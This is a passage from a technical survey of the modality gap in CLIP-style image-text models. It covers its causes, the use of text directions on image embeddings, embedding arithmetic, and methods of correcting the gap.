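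Some evidence suggests that the modalities differ by more than an offset. If they differed only by an offset, each class would have the same neighbours among the image means as among the text embeddings. Schrodi and colleagues ranked each class's neighbours in both modalities and measured the disagreement on a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 0.5 is the value expected for unrelated rankings. CLIP scored 0.34 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but about 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and on three 100-class subsets of ImageNet. This is surprising for a model trained to match the two modalities. One possible reason is that the measure covers the whole ranking, and most classes in a set of a hundred have little to do with the class whose neighbours are being ranked.

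### Random starting positions

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to the networks' state before training. An untrained network already maps its inputs into a narrow cone. Two outputs of a ResNet with random weights have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and cones appear even when the inputs are pure noise. They prove that a random layer with the common ReLU activation very probably increases the cosine similarity between its inputs, so deeper networks have narrower cones. Each set of random weights puts the cone in a different place, so two separately initialised encoders start apart, at a distance of 1.19 in their experiment.

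To test how much the starting gap matters, they trained two small versions of CLIP on COCO. In the ordinary version, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the other, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which reduced the starting gap to 0.04, and training then widened it to 0.75. Training can therefore create a gap even when there is almost none at the start, although the larger starting gap led to a larger final gap in this small experiment.

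Later work suggests that initialisation is even less important. Mager and colleagues gave two encoders identical weights and the same kind of input, and a gap still formed. Schrodi and colleagues found that training can close a large initial gap if the captions describe the images completely.

### Temperature and the loss

The contrastive loss compares images only with texts, so it does not directly penalize placing all the image embeddings close together. How much this matters depends on the temperature $\tau$, which in CLIP falls to 0.01 by the end of training.

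Mager and colleagues isolated the effect of training by using only images. They made two distorted copies of each picture of a handwritten digit and passed them to two image encoders. The encoders started with the same weights but did not share them afterwards, so any gap between their outputs had to come from training. They also fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, once with a learned temperature and once while raising the temperature to 0.70.

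| Training | Temperature | Distance between means | Accuracy of modality classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two image encoders | 0.01 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Digits, two image encoders | well above 0.09 | about 0.07 | about 50% |
| CLIP on COCO | learned, from 0.01 | 0.88 | 99.98% |
| CLIP on COCO | raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 50.1% |

For the digits, the embeddings went abruptly from separate to mixed at a temperature near 0.09. They had initially hypothesised that the form of the loss, not temperature, causes the gap, but in these results whether a gap appeared depended on temperature. Liang and colleagues had already found that CLIP's gap shrinks steadily as the fine-tuning temperature rises. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also attributes the gap to the loss, because it remained in an idealised setting without the other suspected causes, and proposes calling it the "contrastive gap".

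Mager and colleagues explain the role of temperature by looking at the loss as $\tau$ approaches zero. Write $a_{ij}$ for the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss for image $i$ is then approximately

$$L_i \approx \frac{\max_j a_{ij} - a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

The loss is about zero if the right caption ranks first. If a wrong caption has a cosine 0.05 higher, the loss at $\tau = 0.01$ is about 5. When the encoders can't correct the ranking, they can still reduce the loss by bringing all the cosines closer together.

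The argument explains the narrow cones better than it explains the distance between them. The loss depends only on differences between cosines, and those differences are equally small whether two tight clusters lie in the same place or far apart. The digit experiment shows that the clusters separate, but this does not follow from the derivation.

Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, rescaled them to length one, and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's own temperature, the loss was lowest at the original gap of 0.82, but at higher temperatures, closing the gap reduced the loss. However, bringing the two means together also shortens them, so rescaling enlarges the differences among image embeddings and among text embeddings. With the averages given earlier, differences between cosines grow by about a fifth. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature,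 and may explain part of the rise in loss when the gap is closed at CLIP's own temperature.

An experiment by Schrodi and colleagues also suggests that the gap can adjust the uncertainty of a model's predictions in place of the temperature. They trained a model on full captions and then fine-tuned it on captions cut to a quarter of their length, which made its predictions less certain. The gap grew much more when they froze the temperature than when they let it adjust, but the predictions ended up similarly uncertain.

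### Mismatched pairs and short captions

A low temperature makes closing the gap harmful only if some pairs are hard to match. Liang and colleagues simulated six pairs on a three-dimensional sphere and placed two of the images closer to each other's captions than to their own. At low temperature, closing the gap then increased the loss, but it did not when they removed the mismatch.

Levi and Gilboa found the same division in real data. They moved the mean of the image embeddings towards the origin and computed the loss separately for pairs that CLIP matched correctly and those it did not. The loss fell for the correct pairs and rose for the others, and the total loss was lowest near the mean's original position. They suspect that many of the errors are valid matches, because several captions in a large batch may fit the same picture while the loss counts only one as right. They also report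 that common subjects, for which this happens most often, lie closer to the mean of their modality.

Schrodi and colleagues attribute the gap to captions containing less information than images. A photograph may show a dog, its colour, the beach and the weather, while the caption mentions only the dog. The image alone doesn't determine which details the caption will include, so the image encoder can bring the two embeddings only so close. Beyond that limit, the loss can fall only if the embeddings of unmatched images and texts move apart.

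In two experiments, the gap between image and text embeddings was smaller when captions described more of each image. The first used artificial images of digits that vary in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. The images stayed the same while the captions named the digit and between one and five of these attributes. The gap shrank as the captions named more attributes, and closed when they named all five. The second experiment compared three CLIP models trained on about 12 million web images with full, half or quarter captions.

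They also found that every method of filtering CommonPool reduced the gap. On COCO, filtering lowered the RMG at the second-largest size from 0.60 to between 0.51 and 0.59. This is weaker evidence for their explanation, because filters also remove captions that are wrong. Even shortening the captions doesn't fully separate the two causes, since a shorter caption fits more images and so creates more ambiguous pairs.

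In the digit experiment of Mager and colleagues, both encoders received randomly rotated, cropped and noisy copies of the same picture. Neither had more information than the other, but a gap still opened at low temperature. A gap therefore doesn't require unequal information. A more general condition fits all of these experiments, namely a low temperature combined with pairs that the encoders can't match perfectly. Short captions are probably the main reason encoders can't perfectly match pairs from ordinary web data.

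### Where the theories disagree

Yi and colleagues argue that the contrastive loss tends to close the gap. They prove that, with unlimited data and encoders that can place any input anywhere, the loss is lowest when each image coincides with its caption and the pairs spread evenly over the sphere, which leaves no gap at any temperature. If each modality must stay within a cone, the two cones should still share a centre. A gap remains only if the modalities lie in different lower-dimensional subspaces, and it then shrinks to the smallest angle the subspaces can form. They conclude that this loss of dimensions, known as dimension collapse, is the true origin of the gap. In CLIP ViT-B/32, they do find directions with no variance and subspaces that only partly overlap.

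Mager and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the loss itself creates the gap at low temperature. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether the encoders can match every pair. The first theorem of Yi and colleagues assumes that they can, and in that ideal case Mager and colleagues expect no gap either. Their argument for a gap assumes errors that training cannot remove, which is more realistic for web data because no encoder can predict which details a caption will leave out.

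Further assumptions limit what the collapse theory explains. The result about cones applies only to the loss of a pair exactly at the two centres, and it assumes that each modality spreads symmetrically around its centre. The result about subspaces assumes the collapse and the smallest possible angle, so it doesn't explain why the modalities collapse into different subspaces or predict the angle of 71 to 75 degrees observed in CLIP.

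The theories may still be compatible. In a partial collapse, some coordinates would vary in only one modality, like those that Schrodi and colleagues found. The two digit encoders began with identical weights, and so in the same subspace. If collapse is the immediate cause of their gap, low temperature must have caused the collapse. Measuring the subspaces at several temperatures during training would test this.

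### Encoder size and accuracy

Char and colleagues measured the gap on COCO for their grid of encoder sizes. It shrank fairly steadily as either encoder grew, except for a small rise when the two largest image encoders were paired with the largest text encoders. This pattern does not match the drop in zero-shot accuracy that they found with oversized text encoders, and they conclude that the gap may not be enough to explain zero-shot performance.

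Their other measurements show why the gap can mislead. As the text encoder grew, matched images and captions moved farther apart even though the distance between the means shrank. The embeddings of each modality also spread more evenly over the sphere, which lowers $c_{II}$ and $c_{TT}$ and so reduces the gap without bringing any image closer to its caption. Together, the distance between matched pairs and the evenness of the image embeddings, measured on COCO, explained 81% of the variance in zero-shot performance in a test that left out one model at a time.

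Training data can also widen the gap. Among the unfiltered CommonPool models that Schrodi and colleagues tested, the distance between the mean image and text embeddings on COCO rose from 0.73 for the smallest collection (up to 12.8 million pairs) to 0.875 for the largest (up to 12.8 billion). These models may also differ in size, so the amount of data may not be the only cause of the increase.

Across 98 models, Schrodi and colleagues found that those with larger gaps did slightly better on ImageNet classification and COCO retrieval, although model size and embedding size were more strongly related to performance. When they compared only models trained on the same data, a smaller RMG went with better performance in seven of ten comparisons. Each comparison included 7 to 20 models, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant. One of the significant correlations linked a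 larger RMG to higher ImageNet accuracy among ten models trained on DataComp-1B.

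## Using a text direction on image embeddings

People apply text directions to image embeddings even though images and texts occupy separate regions of the space. This works best if every image embedding differs from its caption's embedding by the same vector. The difference between two caption embeddings then equals the difference between the matching image embeddings, because the shared vector cancels.

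### How the gap cancels

Let caption $i$ have the embedding $t_i = m + s_i$, where $m$ is common to all texts and $s_i$ is the content. Let the matching image have the embedding $x_i = m + s_i + g$, with the same gap vector $g$ for every pair. For two prompts $a$ and $b$, the text direction is $d = t_a - t_b = s_a - s_b$, and the score of an image along it is

$$d\cdot x_i = d\cdot t_i + d\cdot g$$

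The last term is the same for every image, so a constant gap is enough for images to rank along $d$ in the same order as their captions. If $g$ is also perpendicular to the differences in content, then $d\cdot g = 0$ and each image gets exactly its caption's score, so a threshold of zero works for both. If $d\cdot g$ is not zero, every image's score shifts towards the same prompt, and a man-woman classifier might label too many people as men.

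As an example, let the second coordinate stand for gender and the third for modality:

$$t_{\pm} = (0.48,\ \pm 0.36,\ -0.8), \qquad x_{\pm} = (0.48,\ \pm 0.36,\ 0.8)$$

All four vectors have length one. Each image has a cosine of −0.28 with its own caption but 0.74 with the image of the other gender, so the gap between images and captions is severe. The right caption still ranks first because the wrong one has a cosine of −0.54 with the image. The text difference, $(0, 0.72, 0)$, equals the image difference, and images and captions both score ±0.26 along it.

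### How well the conditions hold

*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) developed this argument for the reverse case of training a classifier on image embeddings and applying it to text. The paper proves that, under both conditions, a linear classifier trained with a squared loss and a penalty on large weights gives the same output for an image and its caption. A weight along $g$ would only add a constant to the output, which increases the loss, so training sets it to zero.

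One way to test whether the gap between image and text embeddings is constant is to subtract each caption's embedding from its image's embedding and compare the result with the average of all such vectors. For single COCO pairs in CLIP, the mean cosine was 0.70. For averages over a class, it was 0.94 on COCO and 0.83 on ImageNet. Squaring these cosines shows that the part along the average vector accounts for about half of the squared length for a single pair, 88% for a COCO class and 69% for an ImageNet class. The gap is therefore only roughly constant, and varies less between classes than between single pairs.

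To test orthogonality, they computed the cosine between the average gap and each image's deviation from the mean image. The cosines averaged 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The average is little evidence of orthogonality, because deviations from a mean cancel out in every direction. But random directions in 512 dimensions would give a standard deviation of about 0.04, so images vary only a little more along the gap than along an arbitrary direction. This supports orthogonality for image content in general but does not guarantee it for any one concept. One can check a particular direction $d$ by computing $d\cdot(\bar{x}-\bar{t})$ from a sample of images and captions.

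The proof also assumes that image embeddings average to zero once the gap component is removed. Zhang and colleagues take this as confirmed because they report coordinates that average 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.02. But over 512 coordinates, a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a vector of length about 0.45, which is not close to zero for embeddings of length one. When the mean is not zero, a classifier without a bias term can use the gap direction in place of one, and its scores then shift when it receives text instead of images.

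### Noise in single pairs

Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, added a noise term to the description. They write the difference between an image and its caption as

$$x_i - t_i = g + \epsilon_i$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is approximately Gaussian. They attribute the noise to the low training temperature, at which the loss is nearly zero as soon as the right caption wins by a small margin, so nothing pulls the pair closer. In random groups of 100 COCO pairs, the average gap was 0.83 long and pointed in nearly the same direction every time (0.99). Averaging over 100 pairs would produce this agreement even if single pairs differed greatly, so it adds little to the earlier evidence that the gap is constant.

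The noise is about as long as the gap. In the 2023 measurements, the difference between an image and its caption had an average length of 1.18. Subtracting the gap, a constant vector of length 0.82, leaves noise of length about 0.85. If this noise is spread evenly over 512 dimensions, its typical component along any one direction is only 0.04, so it hardly affects a score along a single direction, but all of it affects a system that uses the whole embedding.

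*Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* trained a caption generator on text embeddings alone and then gave it image embeddings. Making the generator tolerant to noise helped far more than removing the constant gap between image and text embeddings. With neither change, it scored 13.0 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions. Centring alone raised the score to 25.2, adding random noise to the text embeddings during training raised it to 87.6, and doing both raised it to 93.3.

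Some of the remaining difference between images and texts must depend on the class. Random errors should largely average out within a class, yet 31% of the squared length of an ImageNet class's gap was not part of the common vector. Subtracting two prompts does not recover this class-dependent part.

### When images differ in ways that texts do not

To see the consequences, add to the example a fourth coordinate that no text uses, and let part of the visual difference between men and women fall there:

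$$t_{\pm} = (0.48,\ \pm 0.36,\ -0.8,\ 0), \qquad x_{\pm} = (0.48,\ \pm 0.216,\ 0.8,\ \pm 0.288)$$

The right caption still ranks first, with a cosine of −0.33 against −0.49, and the two images still have opposite signs along the text direction. But the image difference is now $(0, 0.432, 0, 0.576)$. Its cosine with the text direction is 0.6, so the text direction captures only 36% of its squared length. Projecting out the text direction would leave the fourth coordinate unchanged, and a new classifier could still predict gender from it.

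The contrastive loss does little to prevent this. A derivation in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* shows that the gradient for an image embedding is a weighted sum of differences between text embeddings:

$$\nabla_{x_i} L \propto \sum_j \alpha_j\,(t_j - t_i)$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ depend on how strongly the model matches image and text. All texts have the same fourth coordinate, so the loss does not directly change that coordinate in the image embeddings. Real image embeddings all come from one network, so updates to that network can still change such coordinates indirectly.

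### Scoring needs less than moving

Scoring images along a direction requires only that those with more of the concept tend to score higher. Suppose that the mean embeddings of two equally common groups of images differ by $\delta$, and that within each group the embeddings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. With the best threshold, a direction at angle $\theta$ to $\delta$ classifies images with accuracy

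$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the best direction has an accuracy of 95%, a direction with a cosine of 0.6 to it still gets 84%, and one with a cosine of 0.3 gets 69%. Good zero-shot accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a text direction matches the visual difference.

Moving an image embedding is more demanding. One adds a multiple of the text difference and rescales:

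$$x' = \frac{x + \lambda d}{\lVert x + \lambda d\rVert}$$

In the first version of the example, subtracting the text difference from $x_+$ gives exactly $x_-$. In the version with four coordinates, the best step along the text direction has length 0.432, while the text difference has length 0.72. The best step raises the cosine with $x_-$ from 0.74 to 0.83, and longer steps raise it to at most 0.84. The full step of 0.72 overshoots and gives 0.82 after rescaling. A text contrast thus misses part of the change and does not give the right step size.

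### Embedding arithmetic in image search

*Embedding Arithmetic of Multimodal Queries for Image Retrieval* (Couairon, Douze and colleagues, 2021) introduces SIMAT, a benchmark for editing image embeddings with text directions. It contains 5,989 cropped photographs, each labelled with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a man sitting on a chair. Each of the 17,996 queries specifies a change to one of these labels, such as "man" to "woman". The method subtracts the old word's embedding from the new word's, adds $\lambda$ times the result to the image embedding, and retrieves the closest other image. A separate image-text model, OSCAR, then checks whether the retrieved image fits the full target caption.

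| Method, with unmodified CLIP | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text difference, $\lambda = 1$ | 15.9% |
| Text difference, $\lambda = 3$ | 35.4% |
| Replace the image with its closest caption, then add the difference | 39.7% |
| Search with the full target caption | 65.9% |

Discarding the image and editing the closest caption instead worked slightly better. By contrast, *Let's Transfer Transformations of Shared Semantic Representations* (2019) had found, with a different embedding model, that a learned transformation of the image embedding did better than going through text. Even the full target caption succeeded only two thirds of the time, so some failures come from the search or the judge, not the arithmetic.

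The benefit of a larger $\lambda$ is easier to understand from the ranking. For a candidate image $y$, the cosine with the edited vector is proportional to

$$y\cdot x + \lambda\, y\cdot d$$

The first term is larger for images that resemble the original, and the second is larger for images with the new concept. A larger $\lambda$ gives the requested change more weight. Rescaling divides every candidate's score by the same number, so it doesn't affect the search. Couairon and colleagues describe a frequent failure in which the retrieved image has the right new object but the wrong relation.

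Some of the difficulty is specific to the original model. Couairon and colleagues report large improvements from training only a linear layer on top of each frozen encoder with COCO. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, CLIP fine-tuned with its usual loss scored 36.0 on SIMAT at $\lambda = 1$. Adding loss terms that bring matching pairs together and spread the embeddings out raised the score by 18%.

A high score on such a benchmark need not mean that a model combined the text with the image. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) tests newer retrieval models, several of them built on vision-language chat models, on queries that pair an image with text describing a change to it. On the CIRR benchmark, six of these models scored between 23.7 and 31.9 with both inputs and lost only 0.9 to 8.7 points when they received the text alone. SIMAT is probably less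 vulnerable to this problem, because a word pair names only one of the three elements that the judge checks.

### Text differences in image editing

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, used text differences to edit pictures with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time. Its decoder turns a CLIP image embedding back into a picture. To edit a photograph, they subtracted the embedding of a caption describing it from that of the desired caption and scaled the difference to a unit vector $v$. They then rotated the image embedding towards $v$:

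$$x_\theta = \frac{\sin((1-\theta)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,x + \frac{\sin(\theta\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,v$$

Here $\Omega$ is the angle between $x$ and $v$, and $\theta$ is the fraction of that angle by which $x$ is rotated toward $v$. The result always has length one. They typically stopped at a $\theta$ between 0.25 and 0.50. If $x$ and $v$ are perpendicular, these values rotate $x$ by 22.5 and 45 degrees, which is equivalent to adding 0.41 or 1.0 times $v$ to $x$ and rescaling to length one.

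These steps are large, since a 45-degree rotation shrinks everything else in the image embedding by 29%. That includes the constant part that all images share, so the result moves away from the region of real images. The decoder evidently still works on such embeddings, at least in the four edits that Ramesh and colleagues show. These include an adult lion becoming a cub and a winter landscape turning to autumn, but they give no success rate. Replacing the baseline caption with "a photo", or leaving it out, also worked well, which suggests that the decoder doesn't need a precise contrast between captions.

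The decoder worked less well when the whole embedding came from text. In a smaller version of the system, feeding it caption embeddings directly gave a Fréchet Inception Distance (a measure of how far generated images depart from real ones) of 16.55, compared with 7.99 when a model first predicted an image embedding from the caption. Arithmetic on image embeddings alone can also fail. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) found that averaging two image embeddings blended their content, but subtracting part of an image produced strange pictures.

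Later editing methods rely on differences more explicitly. *DeltaEdit* (2023) trains a network to turn the difference between two CLIP image embeddings into an edit for an image generator, then gives it a text difference at the time of use. Training needs no text, but the method assumes that image and text differences are interchangeable. *Difference Inversion* (2025) combines the two because the image difference alone missed specifics such as a cabin becoming a castle. It captions both images, subtracts the caption embeddings and interpolates between the text and image differences. The gain from combining them implies that they are not the same vector.

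### Text-derived and image-derived directions

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, training classifiers on either text or image embeddings and testing both on images. For COCO, the task was to detect 80 kinds of object, and the text classifier was trained on captions. For ImageNet, the text classifier was trained on 64,000 prompts made from the class names and 80 templates, and the image classifier on 40,000 labelled photographs.

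| Classifier | Trained on | COCO, macro F1 | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Images | 67.9% | 70.9% |
| Linear | Text | 48.3% | 49.5% |
| Small neural network | Images | 71.6% | 66.9% |
| Small neural network | Text | 59.3% | 45.5% |

Macro F1 accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, averaged over the 80 kinds of object. The linear classifiers scored about 20 points lower when trained on text instead of images. Centring changed this loss by only about a point, so a constant offset is not the main cause.

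For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the prompts. The text classifier was 99.7% accurate on other prompts, which required learning little about which features matter in photographs. It was only 49.5% accurate on images, below the 56.5% that Oldfield and colleagues obtained with CLIP ViT-B/32 by using prompt embeddings directly as weights. If the encoders are comparable, averaging and subtracting prompt embeddings works better than training a classifier on them.

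These comparisons measure accuracy rather than the cosine between the two directions, which is what matters for moving or removing a concept. The cosine is easy to compute from labelled images by subtracting one group's mean embedding from the other's and comparing the difference with the text direction. Matched pairs of images are even better because they hold everything else fixed. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) uses such pairs to test whether adding a red patch to chest X-rays shifts their embeddings consistently. It measures the cosines between individual shifts, their cosines with the mean shift, the variance explained by the leading components, and how similar the shifts remain after their mean is subtracted. The last measure would reveal a second common pattern that a single direction misses.

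A direction computed from labelled images includes whatever else varies with the label. If the men in a dataset are older than the women, the difference between their mean embeddings also points towards age. In *CLIP2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2021) met a similar problem when they extracted principal components from centred image embeddings and used the text encoder to name them. One component could combine several attributes, such as age and expression, so they used the words to split it. Matched prompts avoid the sampling bias of an image dataset, but they may carry associations that the text encoder learned.

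### Extending text directions to other vision models

An image model trained without text has no text encoder, but a linear map can connect it to CLIP. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, passed ImageNet's training images through both models and fitted a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that predict the CLIP embedding from the other model's features $f(x)$:

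$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum_x \lVert W^{\top}f(x) + b - x_{\text{CLIP}}\rVert^2$$

This needs no labels or captions. One can then compare the mapped features with any text embedding. Before rescaling, the score along a text direction is

$$d\cdot(W^{\top}f(x)+b) = (Wd)\cdot f(x) + d\cdot b$$

so $Wd$ is a concept direction in the other model's own space. Moayeri and colleagues also tried learning the reverse map, from CLIP to the other model, and found it less effective. They suggest that CLIP's embeddings have too few dimensions to predict the larger feature vectors of most other models.

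*Text2Concept*, by Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, reports that image models trained on ImageNet without labels reached 85% accuracy on a task with 17 broad categories. It also tests individual attributes using a standard ResNet-50 on RIVAL10, a dataset labeled with 28 attributes. The average AUROC was 0.8. This is the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was at least 0.75 for 72% of the attributes.

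A linear classifier trained to predict an image's class from its 28 attribute scores was 93.8% accurate, compared with 94.5% for a classifier given the true attribute labels. The AUROC is better evidence than these accuracies that the directions represent the attributes named in their text, because the scores could carry information about the class without measuring those attributes.

Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, use the reverse map to find out which concepts an image classifier relies on. They train a linear map $h$ from CLIP to the classifier's features and another map $g$ back again. Both must reproduce the features of the same images in the other model. A further term requires embeddings to survive a round trip through both maps, which lets text take part in the training even though the image classifier cannot process it. The concept vector is $v_c = h(t_c)$, and the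 sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $c$ is

$$S_{c,k} = w_k\cdot v_c$$

where $w_k$ contains the weights of the last layer for that class. Nicolson and colleagues use single text embeddings, not contrasts, so the modality gap passes through $h$ as well. If the gap is constant, however, it adds the same amount to every concept's sensitivity for a given class, and the ranking of concepts stays the same.

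They tested the method by planting a bias in a chest X-ray classifier. They removed from the training data all patients who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device such as a tube or pacemaker, so that every remaining patient with atelectasis had a device. They then used BiomedCLIP, a medical CLIP-style model, to rank 5,000 sentences from clinical reports by the classifier's sensitivity to them. Of the top 50 sentences for atelectasis, 44 mentioned devices and 2 were relevant to atelectasis itself, compared with 13 and 28 for a classifier trained on the full data.

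The test shows that the method can detect a strong bias when an unbiased model is available for comparison. The 13 device sentences for the ordinary classifier are harder to interpret. That classifier may also rely on devices, since many patients with atelectasis have them, or the linear map may be inaccurate. Nicolson and colleagues mention noise in the gradients as well, but this seems unlikely here because the gradient of a linear last layer is its weights.

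TextCAVs came third in a competition to find faults planted in ImageNet classifiers, and its developers used it to identify all four faults whose nature the organisers had kept secret. According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), they compared the faulty classifier's sensitivity to each concept with the original classifier's. They still had to remove concepts they expected to be irrelevant. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) takes a similar approach, using CLIP as a proxy for the classifier and a language model to propose the attributes to test.

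### Concepts that transfer badly

Zhang and colleagues also compared transfer concept by concept. They trained classifiers on image embeddings from deliberately skewed datasets, then used prompts such as "a photo of a {species} in the {place}" to predict how accurate the classifiers would be on each group of images. The classifiers had to identify the type of bird in Waterbirds, gender in FairFace, and triangles or squares in artificial images of coloured shapes.

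| Group | Accuracy predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 33% | 32% |
| Landbirds on water | 70% | 65% |
| Black faces | 91% | 90% |
| White faces | 94% | 96% |
| Orange squares | 30% | 3% |
| Green triangles | 16% | 6% |
| Pink triangles | 50% | 99% |
| Red triangles | 57% | above 99% |

The predictions were close for birds and faces. For shapes, they correctly identified the two worst groups but were far off for others. Zhang and colleagues count pink triangles as a correctly discovered weakness because the training data contained none, but the classifier got 99% of them right. Flat coloured shapes are unlike most captioned photographs, which may be why the text-based predictions were less accurate for them.

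Prompt wording also affected the results. On FairFace, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy across groups rose from 0.18 to 0.70 when the prompts put age, race and gender in a sentence instead of a bare list. When a concept seems to transfer badly, the cause may therefore be the prompt.

Text can also correct an image classifier, though less fully than labelled images can. When Zhang and colleagues continued training the Waterbirds classifier on prompts for the groups it got wrong, its accuracy on images of waterbirds on land rose from 32% to 56%. A method that used background labels for the training images reached 74%. For landbirds on water, the two methods did about equally well, at 83% and 82%.

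Zhang and colleagues expect particular difficulty with low-level properties that are hard to put into words, such as texture and object orientation. Relations between objects are also difficult, judging by the failures on SIMAT. The evidence on colour is mixed. The predictions for coloured shapes were poor, but Moayeri and colleagues found that some image models connected to CLIP by a linear map recognised colours better than CLIP itself. In those cases, the text direction was good enough, and CLIP's image encoder was the limitation.

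## Correcting for the gap, and whether it helps

Scoring images along a text direction needs no correction for the modality gap if the gap is roughly constant, because a constant offset only moves the threshold. Some other uses of the embedding space are much more sensitive to the gap. Corrections range from subtracting two averages to training a new model, and several can lower accuracy.

### Centring each modality

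Centring subtracts from each embedding the mean of its own modality and rescales the result to length one:

$$x' = \frac{x-\bar{x}}{\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert}, \qquad t' = \frac{t-\bar{t}}{\lVert t-\bar{t}\,\rVert}$$

This correction requires a sample of images and a sample of texts, which don't have to be matched or labelled. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use it to search collections that contain both images and texts, and call the method GR-CLIP (for "gap-removed").

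In a zero-shot classifier, centring changes the score of class $c$, before rescaling, to

$$(x-\bar{x})\cdot(t_c-\bar{t}) = x\cdot t_c - \bar{x}\cdot t_c - (x-\bar{x})\cdot\bar{t}$$

The last term is the same for every class. The term $\bar{x}\cdot t_c$ is the average score of class $c$ over the sample of images, so centring gives all classes the same average score. This helps if the model scores some classes too high, but hurts if some classes really are more common. Suppose a man-woman classifier with its threshold at zero is 95% accurate for both groups, and each group's scores are normally distributed with the same spread. Centring on a sample in which 90% of the images show men moves the threshold close to the men's average score and lowers accuracy on men to 63%.

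Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, measured the effect of centring on ten classification datasets. It ranged from a loss of 4.2 points on Flowers102 to a gain of 4.1 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Flowers102 has the second most uneven class sizes of the ten, which may explain the loss. When the EuroSAT prompts used only "a photo of a" and did not mention satellites, the gain was 15.3 points, probably because the average scores of the classes were more skewed before centring.

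Subtracting a mean computed on another dataset leaves part of the offset in place. If the mean of the images in use differs from the subtracted mean by $e$, every image embedding keeps the vector $e$, which adds $e\cdot t_c$ to the score for class $c$. For example, centring chest X-rays with the mean of holiday photographs would leave whatever X-rays have in common in each embedding, and so favour any prompt that resembles it.

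### Shifting one modality towards the other

The correction that Liang and colleagues introduced moves the modalities together along the difference of their means, $g = \bar{x}-\bar{t}$:

$$x' = x - \alpha g, \qquad t' = t + \alpha g$$

followed by rescaling. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the two means meet halfway. One can also move a single modality by the whole of $g$. The data requirements are the same as for centring, but the result is not. Centring removes the constant part of every embedding, whereas the shift leaves both modalities with a large constant part that they now share.

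Sato and colleagues work out what this does to a classifier. Before rescaling, the score of class $c$ becomes

$$x\cdot t_c + \alpha\, x\cdot g - \alpha\, g\cdot t_c - \alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

For a given image, only the third term adds a different amount to each class. Since $-g\cdot t_c = \bar{t}\cdot t_c - \bar{x}\cdot t_c$, the shift favours classes whose prompts are close to the average prompt and far from the average image. Moving only the prompts avoids this term, but rescaling them brings back a similar bias, because those classes have shorter shifted prompts and dividing by a smaller length raises their scores.

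Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, remove the cause of the bias. They compute the principal components of the prompt embeddings, put them in the columns of $V$, and shift the prompts along

$$g' = g - VV^{\top}g$$

This vector has the same dot product with every prompt, so moving all the prompts along it by the same amount doesn't change which one scores highest for an image, even after rescaling. But $g'$ may be very short, because a thousand class prompts can vary in nearly all of 512 dimensions, which leaves almost nothing of $g$. In such cases, an approximate version can ignore components with little variance, which lowers accuracy somewhat.

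### Dropping coordinates and mapping between modalities

Because a few coordinates differ most between images and texts, one could set those coordinates to zero in both modalities:

$$x'_k = t'_k = 0 \quad \text{for } k \in S$$

A sample of each modality is enough to choose the set $S$. Using CLIP ViT-B/32, Yi and colleagues compared this removal with a shift and with their own projection. The angles in the table are between the mean image and mean text embeddings.

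| Correction | CIFAR-10, angle | CIFAR-10, accuracy | ImageNet, angle | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7° | 89.0% | 71.0° | 63.3% |
| Shift | 7.0° | 81.0% | 51.7° | 60.4% |
| Dropping coordinates | 72.5° | 14.9% | 69.7° | 49.5% |
| Shared-subspace projection | 5.4° | 86.4% | 50.4° | 62.5% |

Dropping coordinates reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy almost to the 10% expected from guessing but reduced the angle by only two degrees, so closing the gap can't have caused the damage. A coordinate that is large and nearly constant across images still contributes a different amount, $x_k t_{c,k}$, to each class's score, and deleting it disturbs the balance between classes. *TEVI* (Mahajan, Rao and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation: single CLIP coordinates don't correspond to concepts, so deleting them doesn't selectively remove the information that captions lack.

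The shift left an angle of 52 degrees on ImageNet. A full shift using ImageNet's own means would have brought the angle close to zero, so either the shift was partial or the means came from other data.

A learned linear map is more flexible. One fits a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ to matched pairs:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \sum_i \lVert Wx_i + b - t_i\rVert^2$$

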